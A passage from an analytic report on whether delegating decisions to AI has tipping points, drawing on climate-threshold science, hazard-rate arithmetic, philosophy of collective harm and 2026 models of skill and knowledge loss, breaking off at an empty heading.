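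Coral reefs are an intermediate case. Young corals need existing reef to settle on, and Lenton and colleagues say warming must eventually fall below 1.5 °C, towards 1 °C, to prevent permanent loss. The University of Southampton's *New reality as world reaches first climate tipping point* (2025) adds that small refuges may survive. Reefs are passing a tipping point, but whether they pass a point of no return depends on how soon the water cools and how much living coral remains.

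### How delegation differs from warming

Governments could bargain over 1.5 and 2 °C because they agree on what a degree is. Delegation to AI has no agreed unit. The United Arab Emirates counts government tasks, the US Census Bureau counts firms that use AI, and Anthropic compares the working hours of agents with those of employees. Nobody can add these figures together or use them to say how close a society is to a critical level. Delegation could still have thresholds, since the Amazon's threshold also depends on several measures, but for now governments cannot set a single headline limit like the one in the Paris Agreement.

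Warming also has a known physical cause and a long record. Ice and sediments show that the Atlantic circulation has switched abruptly many times, and that ice sheets shrank in earlier warm periods. Even with this evidence, scientists can only place the circulation's threshold between 1.4 and 8.0 °C of warming. No earlier society has delegated most of its decisions to AI, so there is no similar record of whether a society can recover from doing so. Sahoo's dates for a threshold depend on assumed rates of decline, so they deserve far less confidence than the climate estimates.

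Unlike ice sheets, people also react to what they expect, and their reactions can change the outcome. A warning about delegation may lead a ministry to keep more staff, or a firm to automate faster to get ahead of its rivals. Deezer's decision to keep AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations is a small example of people pushing back.

Kopp and colleagues are especially sceptical of tipping points in society for related reasons. Later evidence has cast doubt even on white flight, the original example. Large social changes often have causes that go back decades, people continue to contest them afterwards, and only hindsight can show whether they were irreversible. This is a good reason to doubt claims that a particular handover to AI was the point of no return.

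The most important difference between climate change and delegation to AI is how far each leaves people able to correct course. The Breakthrough Institute's *There Is No Climate Tipping Point* argues that humanity "will always have chief agency over the climate". That is too optimistic about ice sheets, which no government could rebuild, but warming does leave parliaments, courts and engineers in place to respond to it. Throp and Laybourn describe a partial exception, "derailment risk", in which the disasters that warming causes take up the attention and money needed to cut emissions. Losing the ability to respond is a side effect of warming but the main danger of delegation, because people who delegate lose the influence they would need to regain control.

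Abrams and colleagues note that a collapsed power grid stays dark until outside crews repair it. A whole society would have no outside crew, so overshoot is a much riskier plan for delegation than for warming. A government that intends to delegate too much for a decade and then pull back is relying on still being as capable then as it is today.

Early delegation, however, is easier to reverse than warming. Much of the carbon dioxide from a coal plant stays in the air for centuries. A ministry can switch off an AI agent tomorrow if it still has people who can do the work. The climate comparison may therefore make the first steps of delegation look more permanent than they are, and the last steps less permanent than they are.

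### What delegation can borrow

The distinction between abrupt, self-amplifying and irreversible change applies to delegation in the same way. In the hypothetical housing office, the wave of resignations was abrupt and self-amplifying but reversible. Calling it a tipping point without saying that it was reversible would suggest that the office could not recover.

Benchmarks can also be used for AI delegation, as they are for climate, as long as nobody presents them as known points at which disaster begins. If the council had told residents that disaster would strike as soon as the office had fewer than twenty caseworkers, an uneventful year with nineteen would discredit its rule. Kopp told Grist he fears that climate science could lose credibility in the same way if people expect a visible catastrophe at 1.5 °C.

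Armstrong McKay and colleagues also show how many local thresholds can produce a gradual overall response. Individual deposits of frozen methane under the sea can tip at different temperatures, so the total release stays roughly proportional to warming. Coral bleaching is also local, but similar heat over a large area can bleach corals across the Great Barrier Reef at nearly the same time.

Human influence over institutions could decline gradually or suddenly. If thousands of offices lose the ability to work without AI at different levels of delegation and in different years, the overall decline will appear gradual. If they all replace their staff with the same AI product at about the same time, many could lose that ability together. Whether society has a threshold may then depend less on how much people delegate than on how uniformly they do it.

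## Why an unknown threshold puts risk on every step

Suppose a society passes the point of no return at one exact level of delegation, and nobody knows which level it is. Any further step might be the one that reaches it, so each step adds to the probability of catastrophe. Delegation can therefore have a point of no return and still add risk at every step, and someone who believes in a threshold cannot dismiss a step just because it is small.

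### From one threshold to many risky steps

As before, let *d* be the share of decisions that AI makes. The argument has four premises.

1. Some level *T* is a point of no return.
2. Nobody knows *T*, but people can judge how probable its different values are. *F(d)* is the probability that *T* lies at or below *d*.
3. A step of size *s* raises delegation from *d* to *d + s*, and nothing cancels it out.
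4. Crossing *T* would be so bad that even a small chance of it matters.

The step crosses the threshold only if *T* lies between *d* and *d + s*, which has probability *F(d + s) − F(d)*. For a small step this is roughly *f(d) × s*, where the density *f(d)* is the rate at which *F* rises at *d*. If people also know that they have not crossed *T* yet, they can rule out every value up to *d*. That leaves 1 − *F(d)* of the probability, so the risk of the step becomes roughly *f(d) × s* / (1 − *F(d)*). Statisticians call *f(d)* / (1 − *F(d)*) the hazard rate. Engineers use it to estimate the chance that a machine that has run for ten years will fail in the eleventh. In *The Economics of Tipping Points*, Li, Crépin and Lindahl review its use in managing natural resources that have unknown tipping points.

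Suppose *T* is equally likely to lie anywhere from 40% to 90% of the decisions in a domain such as welfare benefits. The table shows the risk that a step of one percentage point crosses *T*, and compares it with the risk when everyone knows the threshold is 65%.

| Step | *T* known to be 65% | *T* unknown, seen from the start | *T* unknown, but not yet crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 31% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
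| 50% to 51% | 0 | 2% | 2.5% |
| 64% to 65% | 100% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 80% to 81% | 0 (already crossed) | 2% | 10% |
| 89% to 90% | 0 (already crossed) | 2% | 100% |

The same arithmetic applies to a jar of 50 pills, one of which is deadly. At the start, each pill has a 2% chance of being the deadly one. If someone swallows ten and survives, 40 are left and the next carries a risk of 2.5%. After 40, the risk is 10%. The risk rises because the deadly pill is now one of fewer pills. Someone who can't tell the pills apart takes a risk with each one, even though 49 of the 50 are harmless.

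If a society knew the threshold was at 65%, it could delegate up to 64% without this risk and should then go to almost any length to stop. A society that doesn't know the threshold has no steps free of this risk, and no reason to make a desperate effort to stop at one particular point. Kopp and colleagues reason the same way about 1.5 °C of warming.

Taking smaller steps does not by itself reduce the risk either. In the example, going from 50% to 60% carries a 25% risk whether a government does it in one leap or in ten steps of one point each. Smaller steps would be safer only if people could see that they had crossed *T* and could still go back, but going back from a point of no return is impossible by definition.

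The steep rise in the last column depends on being certain that a threshold exists. If there is only a 50% chance that one exists, and people could always recover otherwise, the next percentage point of delegation carries a risk of 1.1% at 50% delegation and 1.7% at 80%. The risk rises more slowly because each safe step is also evidence that there is no threshold, and reaching 90% unharmed would prove that there is none.

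### Where the argument weakens

A step adds no risk where *F* is flat. In the example, *F* is flat below 40%, and it can be flat higher up as well. If people gave a 70% chance to a threshold between 40% and 50% and a 30% chance to one between 80% and 90%, a society that had safely reached 50% could go on to 80% with no further risk. The claim that every step adds risk therefore holds only in the range where the threshold might be. But assuming that *F* is flat somewhere requires evidence, which is easier to get for low levels of delegation, where institutions can check whether they still work without AI, than for levels that no society has tried.

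When the threshold is unknown, the risk assigned to each step also depends on how delegation is measured. Instead of the share of decisions that AI makes, someone could count how many it makes for each human one. On that scale 40% becomes 0.67 and 90% becomes 9. If *T* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.67 and 9, there is an even chance that it lies above 83%, rather than above 65% as before, and the step from 50% to 51% carries a risk of 0.5% instead of 2%. Both calculations spread the probability evenly over the same range and give the step some risk, but the amounts differ fourfold because delegation has no natural unit.

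The formula for a threshold not yet crossed assumes that people would know if they had crossed it. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, raising a stock such as greenhouse gases to an untried level may set off a catastrophe that arrives only after a random delay. A catastrophe might therefore already be under way because of something people did years ago, and the best policy depends on those past steps.

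If the consequences of crossing *T* are slow to appear, a government that completes a two-year programme of delegation and sees nothing wrong has learned almost nothing about whether society has crossed it. Using the invented range, suppose a society moves quickly to 60% delegation, which gives a 40% chance that it has crossed *T*. Suppose also that the consequences take 20 years on average to appear, with the same chance of appearing in each year. After one year without trouble, the chance that it has crossed is still 39%. The chance falls to 20% after 20 such years and to about 3% only after 60.

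A pause can therefore be worthwhile even for a society that plans to delegate more. Liski and Salanié find that it can be best to stop experimenting and resume later. An earlier version, *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* (Salanié and Liski, 2019), finds that rapid experiments followed by cautious waiting can be optimal, and that a history of fast increase calls for more caution. So two societies at the same level of delegation may need different policies if one took forty years to get there and the other took two.

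The argument also becomes weak once people have probably crossed the threshold. Suppose *T* has a bell-shaped distribution centered near 65%, with a standard deviation of ten points, and people cannot tell whether they have crossed it. Delegating one more point adds 4 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe at 65%, but less than 0.2 at 90%, where they have almost certainly crossed the threshold. Someone who held back only because of the threshold would then have little reason to keep doing so.

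Continuous harm gives a reason that does not disappear in this way. Even if people could never regain control of the housing office, handing over its appeals as well could still leave more families without a home. Economists separate the same two reasons when they calculate a carbon tax. *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, by de Zeeuw and van der Ploeg, splits the best tax into three parts, two for the risk of catastrophe and one for the ordinary damage done by each additional unit of emissions. The third part would remain after the catastrophe, provided emissions still did damage.

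Suppose a thousand housing offices have independent thresholds, each somewhere between 40% and 90% delegation. If all of them raise delegation by one point within that range, about twenty will cross their thresholds, and the number will usually be between 11 and 29. The actual harm across the offices therefore rises in nearly a straight line, although each office fails abruptly. If all thousand use the same AI product and share one threshold, the average is still twenty failures per point, but there is a 98% chance that no office fails and a 2% chance that they all do.

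Crossing one threshold can also make crossing another more likely. In a draft paper, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) model climate tipping points that do this by weakening carbon sinks or strengthening warming. Housing offices could be linked similarly if a failed office sent its applicants to its neighbours and overwhelmed their remaining staff. The first failure would then account for much of the risk of later ones, so counting only the damage in one office would understate the risk of its next step in delegation.

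### What economists advise when the threshold is unknown

In climate economics, a planner who faces an unknown threshold usually slows down but doesn't stop. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, simulated a policymaker who faces abrupt, irreversible shifts in the climate and learns about the threshold by watching how the climate responds in each period. The possibility of tipping raised the optimal carbon tax, by more as time went on, and lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5 °C. The policymaker still accepts some warming and the risk it brings, because cutting emissions is also costly.

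De Zeeuw and van der Ploeg derive a tax against catastrophe that is proportional to the marginal hazard, which is how much each extra unit of greenhouse gas raises the chance of disaster. The tax therefore puts a price on the risk that each step adds. They also advise saving more in case the disaster happens anyway. For delegation, the equivalent might be to keep trained people an institution does not currently need.

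The direction in which an unknown threshold should change policy is much more certain than the size of the change. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a text on computational methods, sets an exercise that adds an irreversible tipping hazard to a climate model. The expected result is a higher cost for each tonne of carbon and earlier emissions cuts, especially if the threshold is low. But according to the text, the size of the increase depends on the hazard the modeller assumes, so it should not be read as a universal multiplier. The text adds that waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, whereas slow learning and fast tipping favour early action.

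The risk of crossing an unknown threshold counts against a step, but the step can still be worth taking at once. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) considers someone who draws down a reserve without knowing the level at which its value will suddenly fall. In one case it is best to go straight into the dangerous range, because the owner would want to use up at least as much of the reserve even after tipping the system. A hospital that has lost half its clerks in an epidemic might be in that position if it would hand its scheduling to AI even knowing that it could never take the work back.

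Choosing a policy is harder when nobody can tell whether the threshold has been crossed. In a model by Tankov (2025), people are reluctant to cut emissions before a tipping point but want protection from the risks after it, and they can detect the crossing only through noisy measurements. The best policy in the model alternates between strong and weak phases as the perceived danger rises and falls.

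*Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle* examines capping actions at a level that nobody may change for a fixed period. Such a cap is pointless if everyone would know at once that they had passed the tipping point, because the best plan would stay the best. If the crossing stays hidden, a plan that looks best today may look wrong to whoever carries it out later, and a binding cap might help. Guillouet and Martimort (2024), in *Acting in the Darkness*, point to the importance of records, because decision-makers who can observe all past actions can reconstruct how the danger and their beliefs about it developed, and can follow the best course. For delegation, institutions would have to keep track of what they have handed over and when, which few do across a whole economy.

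All these results come from models in which the modeller supplies the range of possible thresholds and the damage from crossing them. They support slowing down when the threshold is unknown, but a government cannot use them to work out how much to slow delegation to AI, because nobody has comparable figures for delegation.

### Whether one small contribution matters

Most of these models also give one planner control over the total, but no single planner controls delegation. Thousands of firms and ministries each decide on a tiny part of it, and each can say that its own part makes no difference. Much of the philosophical debate about this excuse goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of Parfit's cases, a thousand torturers each turn a dial up by one notch. No single notch changes what the victim feels, but together they cause agony.

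Parfit suggested that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why an act that makes no difference to the harm should count as part of that set. Christopher Kutz proposes that people are accountable for the joint projects they mean to take part in. But as Kutz acknowledges, much collective harm involves no joint project. Drivers who pollute don't share one, and neither do rival firms that automate.

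Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to answer the excuse using only the consequences of each act. In his example, a village lives off the fish in a small lake. Taking an extra fish makes no difference until the total catch passes some unknown number, and then the fish population crashes. Each villager who takes an extra fish almost certainly does no harm but runs a small risk of causing great harm.

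Kagan works out the size of that risk for a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. A customer has one chance in 25 of triggering an order for 25 birds, so each chicken bought leads, on average, to one more being ordered. A customer's purchase changes the order only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, no matter who was 25th in line. If the total is 67, the butcher orders two crates, and would have ordered two even if any one customer had stayed at home. But Kagan accepts that a customer who knew the butcher's rule, and knew that 66 others were buying, could buy a chicken without adding to the harm.

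In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) replies that people often know enough to be close to that exceptional position. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. The man would print 5,000 more only if sales passed 18,000. One more customer has virtually no chance of causing that, far below the one-in-5,000 chance at which each purchase would lead on average to one extra shirt. Real supply chains have similar buffers, such as unsold meat that is made into dog food. For Budolfson, the chance of making a difference depends above all on how far the current total is from the next threshold.

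This is the case where *F* is flat. Budolfson's customer can be confident because the threshold lies well outside the range where sales will fall. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, points out that buffers move thresholds but don't remove them. To know that an act is harmless, a person needs to know roughly where the buffers end and what everyone else will do, as well as that buffers exist. Such information usually lowers the expected effect of an act, because most acts are nowhere near a threshold, but raises it for anyone who turns out to be right at one.

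Hedden has the stronger argument at high levels of delegation. The T-shirt printer has years of sales figures and made the rule himself, whereas no ministry knows the threshold or how much other institutions will delegate. At low levels, Budolfson may well be right, since an office that has automated one task in a hundred has good evidence that it could take the work back.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosopher's blog post, argues that a buffer that absorbs one person's choice may also absorb the choices of a small group, in which case the group has no more reason to hold back than the individual. The arithmetic of *F* supports this. Before any of the tasks are delegated, the risk of delegating a thousand more is exactly the sum of the risks of the individual tasks, so if the thousand together are dangerous, at least one of them must carry some risk.

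A more troublesome objection is that others would have crossed the threshold anyway. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, discusses Budolfson's argument that if one car trip pushed emissions over a threshold, other people's trips would have done so an instant later, so skipping the trip would only have delayed the harm by a moment too short to notice. Nefsky sees an exception if global emissions peak some day and the peak happens to coincide with a threshold, because each trip before it would then have made the difference. She thinks this very unlikely, and doubts that the expected harm of a single trip is large enough to outweigh its benefits.

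But the argument from an unknown threshold requires only an unlikely coincidence. A forgone trip lowers the peak by a minute amount, and *f* at the peak gives the chance that the threshold lies within that amount. Whether so small a chance matters also depends on how bad the outcome would be. Nefsky's exception does require one correction to the argument, which is that a step adds risk only if it raises the highest level that society eventually reaches.

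Her other objection is about fairness. Ms. Lavish drives a large SUV for fun most Sundays, while Ms. Green, who hardly ever drives, occasionally takes an old car to the woods to hike. If the two trips produce the same emissions and the same enjoyment, judging them by expected harm means condemning both or neither, though most people would object only to Lavish's. Delegation raises the same difficulty. A firm that has automated nearly everything and a clinic that automates its first task may add equal amounts to the total. Marginal risk measures how much harm a step is expected to add, but not who has the better claim to take it.

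The debate also bears on whether ordinary harm is continuous. Nefsky argues that a tiny change in something harmful need not be a tiny harm. For example, a trip might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without making any flood worse. Kagan denies that harm can build up entirely from steps that make no felt difference. When asked about pain, the victim in the torture case says "no" at the lowest setting and "yes" at the highest. The answer has to change between two neighbouring settings, so at least one notch must feel different. In *Making a vague difference* (2024), Gunnemyr judges that Nefsky has exposed serious shortcomings in this reasoning but has not shown that its conclusion is false.

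Hedden also considers what philosophers call parity. Two options are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not exactly equal, as may be true of a career in law and one in music. A series of changes could then lead from a good outcome to a bad one without any single change making things worse. Delegation might contain such series, because a faster permit office whose clerks know less is hard to rank against a slower one whose clerks know more. Hedden argues that on one attractive theory of choice, people should still avoid contributing to the bad outcome.

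### One more task

Suppose AI does 100 of a ministry's 200 equal-sized tasks, and the ministry is about to automate one more, raising AI's share by half a point. Suppose also that the invented range from 40% to 90% applies to the ministry itself, so that beyond *T* it could not rebuild its expertise without outside help. If the ministry knows that it hasn't crossed *T*, then *T* lies between 50% and 90%, and the new task has a 1.25% chance of crossing it. If outside help would cost €400 million, the expected cost is €5 million, which could easily exceed what the ministry saves on one task.

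The same task is a far smaller share of the country's total. Suppose the country has a million such tasks, half of them automated, and the same range applies to the point at which it could no longer restore human influence over any of them. Automating one more task then has a one in 400,000 chance of crossing that point. If automating it saves €50,000, the step is worth taking only if permanently losing that influence would be less bad than losing €20 billion. If the range is instead measured by the number of AI decisions per human decision, the break-even figure is about €100 billion. People who care a great deal about human influence might refuse the step on either figure, but for anyone who values it at an amount between the two, the choice of scale can determine whether the step is worth taking.

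The ministry is therefore more likely to suffer a loss that others could help repair than one that nobody could. The irreparable loss has a tiny probability, and most of it would fall on people outside the ministry, so an official who compares only the ministry's own costs and savings will leave that part out.

A private firm also has to consider its competitors. If it keeps its staff but loses customers to a rival that automates the same work, the total rises anyway and the firm's restraint achieves nothing. If rivals replace half of the automation it holds back, its restraint removes half as much risk as the formula suggests. But if a firm's success with AI leads two competitors to automate the same task, it has added three tasks to the total. No rival can issue the ministry's permits, so more of the ministry's restraint counts, although other ministries may copy whatever it does.

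## When models of lost skill and knowledge predict gradual decline and when collapse

A ministry can take work back from AI only if enough people still know how to do it. Four mathematical models from 2026 describe how people's skills and knowledge change as they rely on AI. Each can produce either gradual decline or collapse, and one or two assumptions decide which. The models cover only part of the loss of human influence, since skilled people can still be powerless. (The papers use the same Greek letters for different things, so a letter's meaning changes from one model to the next.)

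### Skill that needs existing skill to grow back

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models people's ability to cope with unfamiliar problems. They maintain this capacity by exploring, which means diagnosing problems, trying alternatives and correcting mistakes themselves instead of accepting an AI system's first answer. Let *z* be capacity and *s* the amount of exploration, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Capacity changes at the rate

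*dz/dt = η s z^γ (1 − z) − ρ (1 − s) z*

The first term is growth through practice, which slows as capacity approaches its maximum. The second is decay through routine work, where *ρ* is the rate of decay when nobody explores. The exponent *γ* determines whether the model predicts gradual decline or collapse. If *γ* is above 1, low capacity is disproportionately hard to rebuild. Battu assumes this because a team with mentors and established routines gets more out of an hour of practice than a team that has lost them.

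Suppose *γ* is 2. Capacity then holds steady where growth equals decay:

*z (1 − z) = (ρ/η) × (1 − s)/s*

The left side peaks at 0.25, when *z* is 0.5, while the right side keeps rising as people explore less. Once the right side passes 0.25, no level of capacity can sustain itself. If *ρ/η* is 0.1, this happens when exploration falls below about 28.6%. The table shows where capacity settles in a society that starts with plenty of it, both in this case and when *γ* is 0.5.

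| Exploration | Steady capacity, *γ* = 2 | Steady capacity, *γ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.42 |

When *γ* is 2, capacity declines gradually until exploration reaches a threshold of 28.6%. Cutting exploration from 50% to 40% lowers capacity by 0.07, and cutting it from 40% to 30% lowers it by 0.19. Capacity is still about 0.5 just above the threshold, but just below it, capacity eventually falls to zero. When *γ* is 0.5, capacity also falls with each cut in exploration but never collapses. The two cases are hard to tell apart from the first two rows alone.

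Nobody has measured *γ* or *ρ/η* for any real profession. Battu's illustrations set *ρ/η* at 0.25, which moves the threshold from 28.6% to 50% exploration. Battu describes these illustrations as uncalibrated.

The equation also produces hysteresis. At 50% exploration, it has a second solution at a capacity of 0.11. Above that level, capacity returns to 0.89, and below it, capacity keeps shrinking. A society that let exploration drop and later restored it to 50% would therefore recover only if its capacity had stayed above 0.11.

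Suppose capacity decays by 10% a year when nobody explores, and a society with a capacity of 0.63 cuts exploration to 25%, below the tipping point of 28.6%. Its capacity would take about 77 years to fall to 0.11. If the society stopped exploring altogether, the fall would take 17 years.

Even 0.11 is not strictly a point of no return. Battu notes that retraining, or a temporary rise in exploration above its old level, could restore capacity. In the equation, any capacity above zero recovers if people do all the exploring themselves, but at the same assumed rates, recovering from 0.01 to 0.5 would take about a century.

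Battu expects people to overlook the decline, because they need this capacity mainly when circumstances change. In the model, the chance of escaping an outdated routine is roughly proportional to *e^(−c/z)*, where *z* is the capacity and *c* is larger for harder changes. If *c* is 3, a 29% fall in capacity, from 0.89 to 0.63, cuts that chance by three quarters, while familiar work goes on as smoothly as before.

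The collapse also happens only if AI replaces exploration. Battu allows for AI that encourages exploration, for example by asking users for their own diagnosis before showing an answer. More use of such AI would raise capacity, so the share of work that involves AI does not by itself show how close an organisation is to the threshold.

### Accurate advice and the incentive to learn

Battu's model takes the amount of exploration as an input. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), how much people learn depends on what they gain by learning. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of medicine and specific knowledge of the patient, and she learns about both by studying a case. She benefits from what she learns about her patient, while her small contribution to medical knowledge mostly benefits other doctors. If an AI system gives her accurate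 advice about the patient, she has less reason to study the case. She may treat this patient better than before, but she contributes less to general medical knowledge.

Let *X* be the precision of public knowledge, so that a higher *X* means smaller errors. From one period to the next it follows the rule

*1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²*

Here *e* is each person's effort to learn, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and *λ* is how much their effort adds to public knowledge. *Σ²* measures how much the world changes between periods, which makes old knowledge less accurate. If *X* is 5, *Σ²* is 0.1 and nobody learns anything, *X* falls to 3.3 in the next period. To keep it at 5, people would have to add 5 through learning.

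People choose their effort by comparing its cost, *e^α/α*, with their private gain. They stop where

*e^(α − 1) = v × G(X) × g(Y)*

*G(X)* is the chance that their general knowledge is accurate enough, and *g(Y)* is how much a small gain in precision about their own case would raise their chance of getting that case right. *Y* includes the precision of the AI advice, and *v* is a constant. More accurate advice raises *Y* and lowers *g(Y)*, because people who already know most of what matters about their case gain little from studying it. People also make less effort when public knowledge falls, because the details of a case help little if they don't understand the subject.

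Whether this feedback ends in collapse depends on *α*, which sets how steeply the cost of effort rises. When *X* is small, knowledge recovers if *α* is above 1.25 and shrinks further if *α* is below 1.25. The effort needed to maintain a small *X* is proportional to *X²*, so if *X* halves, the necessary effort falls to a quarter. The effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to the power 1/(2(*α* − 1)). If *α* is 1.5, that effort only halves, which is more than enough to maintain *X*. If *α* is 1.2, it falls to 18%, which is too little.

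Above that line, any society that starts with some public knowledge settles at a positive level of it. More accurate AI advice lowers this level gradually, and the level approaches zero only as accuracy grows without limit. Below the line, the model has a second stable state, with no public knowledge. While accuracy is below a critical value, a society with enough knowledge can stay in the state with public knowledge. Beyond that value, this state no longer exists, and every society ends up with no public knowledge, however much it started with.

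This threshold is a level of AI accuracy, so, as with Sahoo's threshold, a society could cross it just because AI improved. A society could also collapse before AI reaches that accuracy if its knowledge is below a minimum level between the two stable states. Below that minimum, people learn too little to stop the decline. Better AI advice raises the minimum, so a society that was safe with last year's AI might be below it with this year's.

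Collapse requires effort to respond very strongly to rewards, with an elasticity above 4. At an elasticity of 4, cutting the reward for learning by 10% would cut effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity for any profession, but they suggest that it is lower where institutions require a minimum of learning, as medical schools do. The elasticity needed for collapse is higher if public knowledge depends less closely on individual effort. If halving everyone's effort reduced the contribution to public knowledge by only 29%, the elasticity would have to be above 8.

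Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in the model is identical and lives for a single period. Real societies have older experts who teach and correct others because they care about their successors or their reputation, and AI advice doesn't remove those motives. If such people add a steady amount of knowledge each period, zero knowledge is no longer a stable state. Acemoglu and colleagues find the same for knowledge that AI systems produce without human effort. AI systems already do this where a computer can check the answers, as in games and mathematical proofs.

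This objection rules out total collapse but not necessarily a sudden drop. A small, steady supply of knowledge raises the lower state only slightly above zero, and a society can still fall into it from the higher one. Only a large supply would eliminate the threshold. Also, if Robbins's experts gained their expertise by studying thousands of cases for their own benefit, a generation that studies fewer cases will produce fewer experts.

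The model also assumes, more doubtfully, that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge, so welfare collapses when that knowledge does. But a patient can benefit from a correct prescription even if no human understands why it works. If AI supplied the general knowledge as well, people could stay healthy and prosperous while understanding less and less, which would be closer to relative disempowerment than to ruin.

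### Two feedbacks that pull in opposite directions

AI adoption can have a threshold even if skills decline smoothly and recover fully. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) describe a population in which everyone works either with AI or without it, and people tend to copy those who do better. The skills of people who work unaided rise towards 1, while those of AI users fall towards a minimum. The benefit of unaided work is proportional to skill. The benefit of AI-assisted work is a fixed amount minus a penalty for crowding, because work done with AI tends to look alike and loses value as more people use AI.

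As more people use AI, average skill falls, which makes unaided work less rewarding and pushes still more people towards AI. Crowding has the opposite effect. Frigerio and colleagues measure the balance with

*Γ = b (1 − s_min) − c*

where *b* is the payoff of fully skilled unaided work, *s_min* is the skill that long-term AI users retain, and *c* is the strength of crowding. In the simplest version, with crowding proportional to the number of AI users, two stable states are possible only if *Γ* exceeds 8*m*. The rate *m* is how often people switch for reasons unrelated to payoff. Otherwise adoption rises and falls smoothly with the benefit of AI.

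In the main example, *b* is 1, *s_min* is 0, *c* is 0.25 and *m* is 0.002, so *Γ* is 0.75, far above the required 0.016. As AI improves, few people use it until its benefit reaches about 0.925. Adoption then jumps from roughly 5% to more than 99%. If the benefit later declines, almost everyone keeps using AI until the benefit falls to about 0.325. Between those two values, a society can have either very few AI users or very many, depending on its history.

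Those figures come from a simplified version that gives every unaided worker the population's average skill, but people who keep working unaided stay in practice. When Frigerio and colleagues simulated 4,000 people with individual skills, the loop became much narrower. In their refined theory, the loop runs from about 0.79 to about 0.96 if skills adjust about as fast as people change how they work. If skills adjust more than about 2.8 times as fast as that, the loop vanishes and adoption no longer has a threshold.

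Its disappearance also has a downside, because the population then tends to split into highly skilled people and people who depend on AI. Average skill would not show this split, so two societies with the same adoption and the same average skill could differ greatly in how many people can take work back from AI.

A threshold also becomes impossible if AI users retain enough skill. With the same values for the other quantities, the simplified theory has two stable states only if long-term users end up with less than about 73% of full skill. More varied AI output weakens crowding, the force that holds adoption back, which makes it harder for a society to return after it has adopted AI. In one comparison, more varied output moved the lower end of the loop from 0.79 to 0.65 and barely changed the upper end.

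This model has no point of no return, because people who go back to unaided work always regain their skills. They stay with AI because the rewards are greater, and a large enough change in the rewards would lead them to return to unaided work. Frigerio and colleagues acknowledge that relearning may become harder after long disuse, and that they hold AI performance fixed while real systems keep changing.

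### The claimed threshold at 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, give the most specific warning of the four papers, a critical level of AI capability at about 85% of that of human experts. Their model has two equations, one for human capability *H* and one for the share of tasks that people delegate, *D*:

*dH/dt = α (H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − β H D*

*dD/dt = γ (K − H)(1 − D) D + δ D (1 − D) D̄*

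In the first, people learn from the tasks they keep and forget through the tasks they delegate. The small number *ε* lets them learn even when they start from zero. In the second, people delegate more when AI capability *K* exceeds their own and when others delegate a lot (*D̄* is average delegation).

The first equation alone produces no sudden collapse. With the paper's baseline rates, holding delegation at 25%, 50% and 75% leaves capability at about 0.80, 0.41 and 0.01, a steep but continuous decline. The second equation makes collapse possible because people delegate more once they fall behind AI, which makes them fall further behind.

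Park and colleagues found the value of 0.85 by simulating 100 people for 200 steps at 50 levels of AI capability (*K*). Everyone began with a capability of about 0.8 and about 10% delegation. By the end, average capability stayed above 0.80 if *K* was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at a *K* of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They placed the threshold where average capability fell most steeply as *K* increased.

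So the figure depends on how the simulations are set up. In the equations themselves, full human capability without delegation remains stable as long as *K* is below 1. The supplement shows that a society starting at 0.95 capability and 2% delegation stays near full capability at every *K* below 1. Park and colleagues attribute the simulations' lower threshold to random fluctuations that push people into dependence. Changing the model's other parameters moves that threshold between roughly 0.82 and 0.92.

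The data behind the model can't show whether there is a threshold either. Park and colleagues took one decline over one period from each of four studies of lost skill and calculated the rate of forgetting that would produce it. For example, a 17% drop over four school sessions gives 4.7% per session. A single drop can't show whether the decline is steady or about to accelerate. For aviation, they also treated the 38% of pilots who failed certain simulator tasks as a 38% loss of capability.

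Park and colleagues also fitted the first equation to mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international school tests, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, it accounted for about 95% of the variation. But they used the share of people who used the internet as a proxy for delegation, and pupils use the internet for many things other than delegating their mathematics. They did not use the second equation, which produces the threshold, in this fit. They accept that the data cannot establish a cause.

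By the figures in Park and colleagues' own table, AI has already passed their capability threshold of 0.85. Their average of four professional benchmarks gives GPT-4 a capability of 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 on a less favourable reading of its bar exam result, and GPT-4.1 0.96 in April 2025. If 0.85 were a real threshold, heavy users of such systems should have been losing their skills for years. Park and colleagues don't specify how long a simulation step lasts in real time, so it is hard to say when the collapse should become visible. They call the threshold a hypothesis that follows from their model, not an established fact.

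The claim of near-permanent loss is weaker still. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, and they say in the supplement that capability would take about 2,000 steps to rise from zero to 0.5. They seem to have extrapolated from the slow start and ignored that learning speeds up as capability returns. Their first equation, with delegation set to zero, gives about 92 steps. Capability takes about as long to fall from 0.8 to 0.05 under full delegation. People in this model can be stuck as long as they keep using AI, but once they stop, they recover about as fast as they declined.

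### What the experiments found

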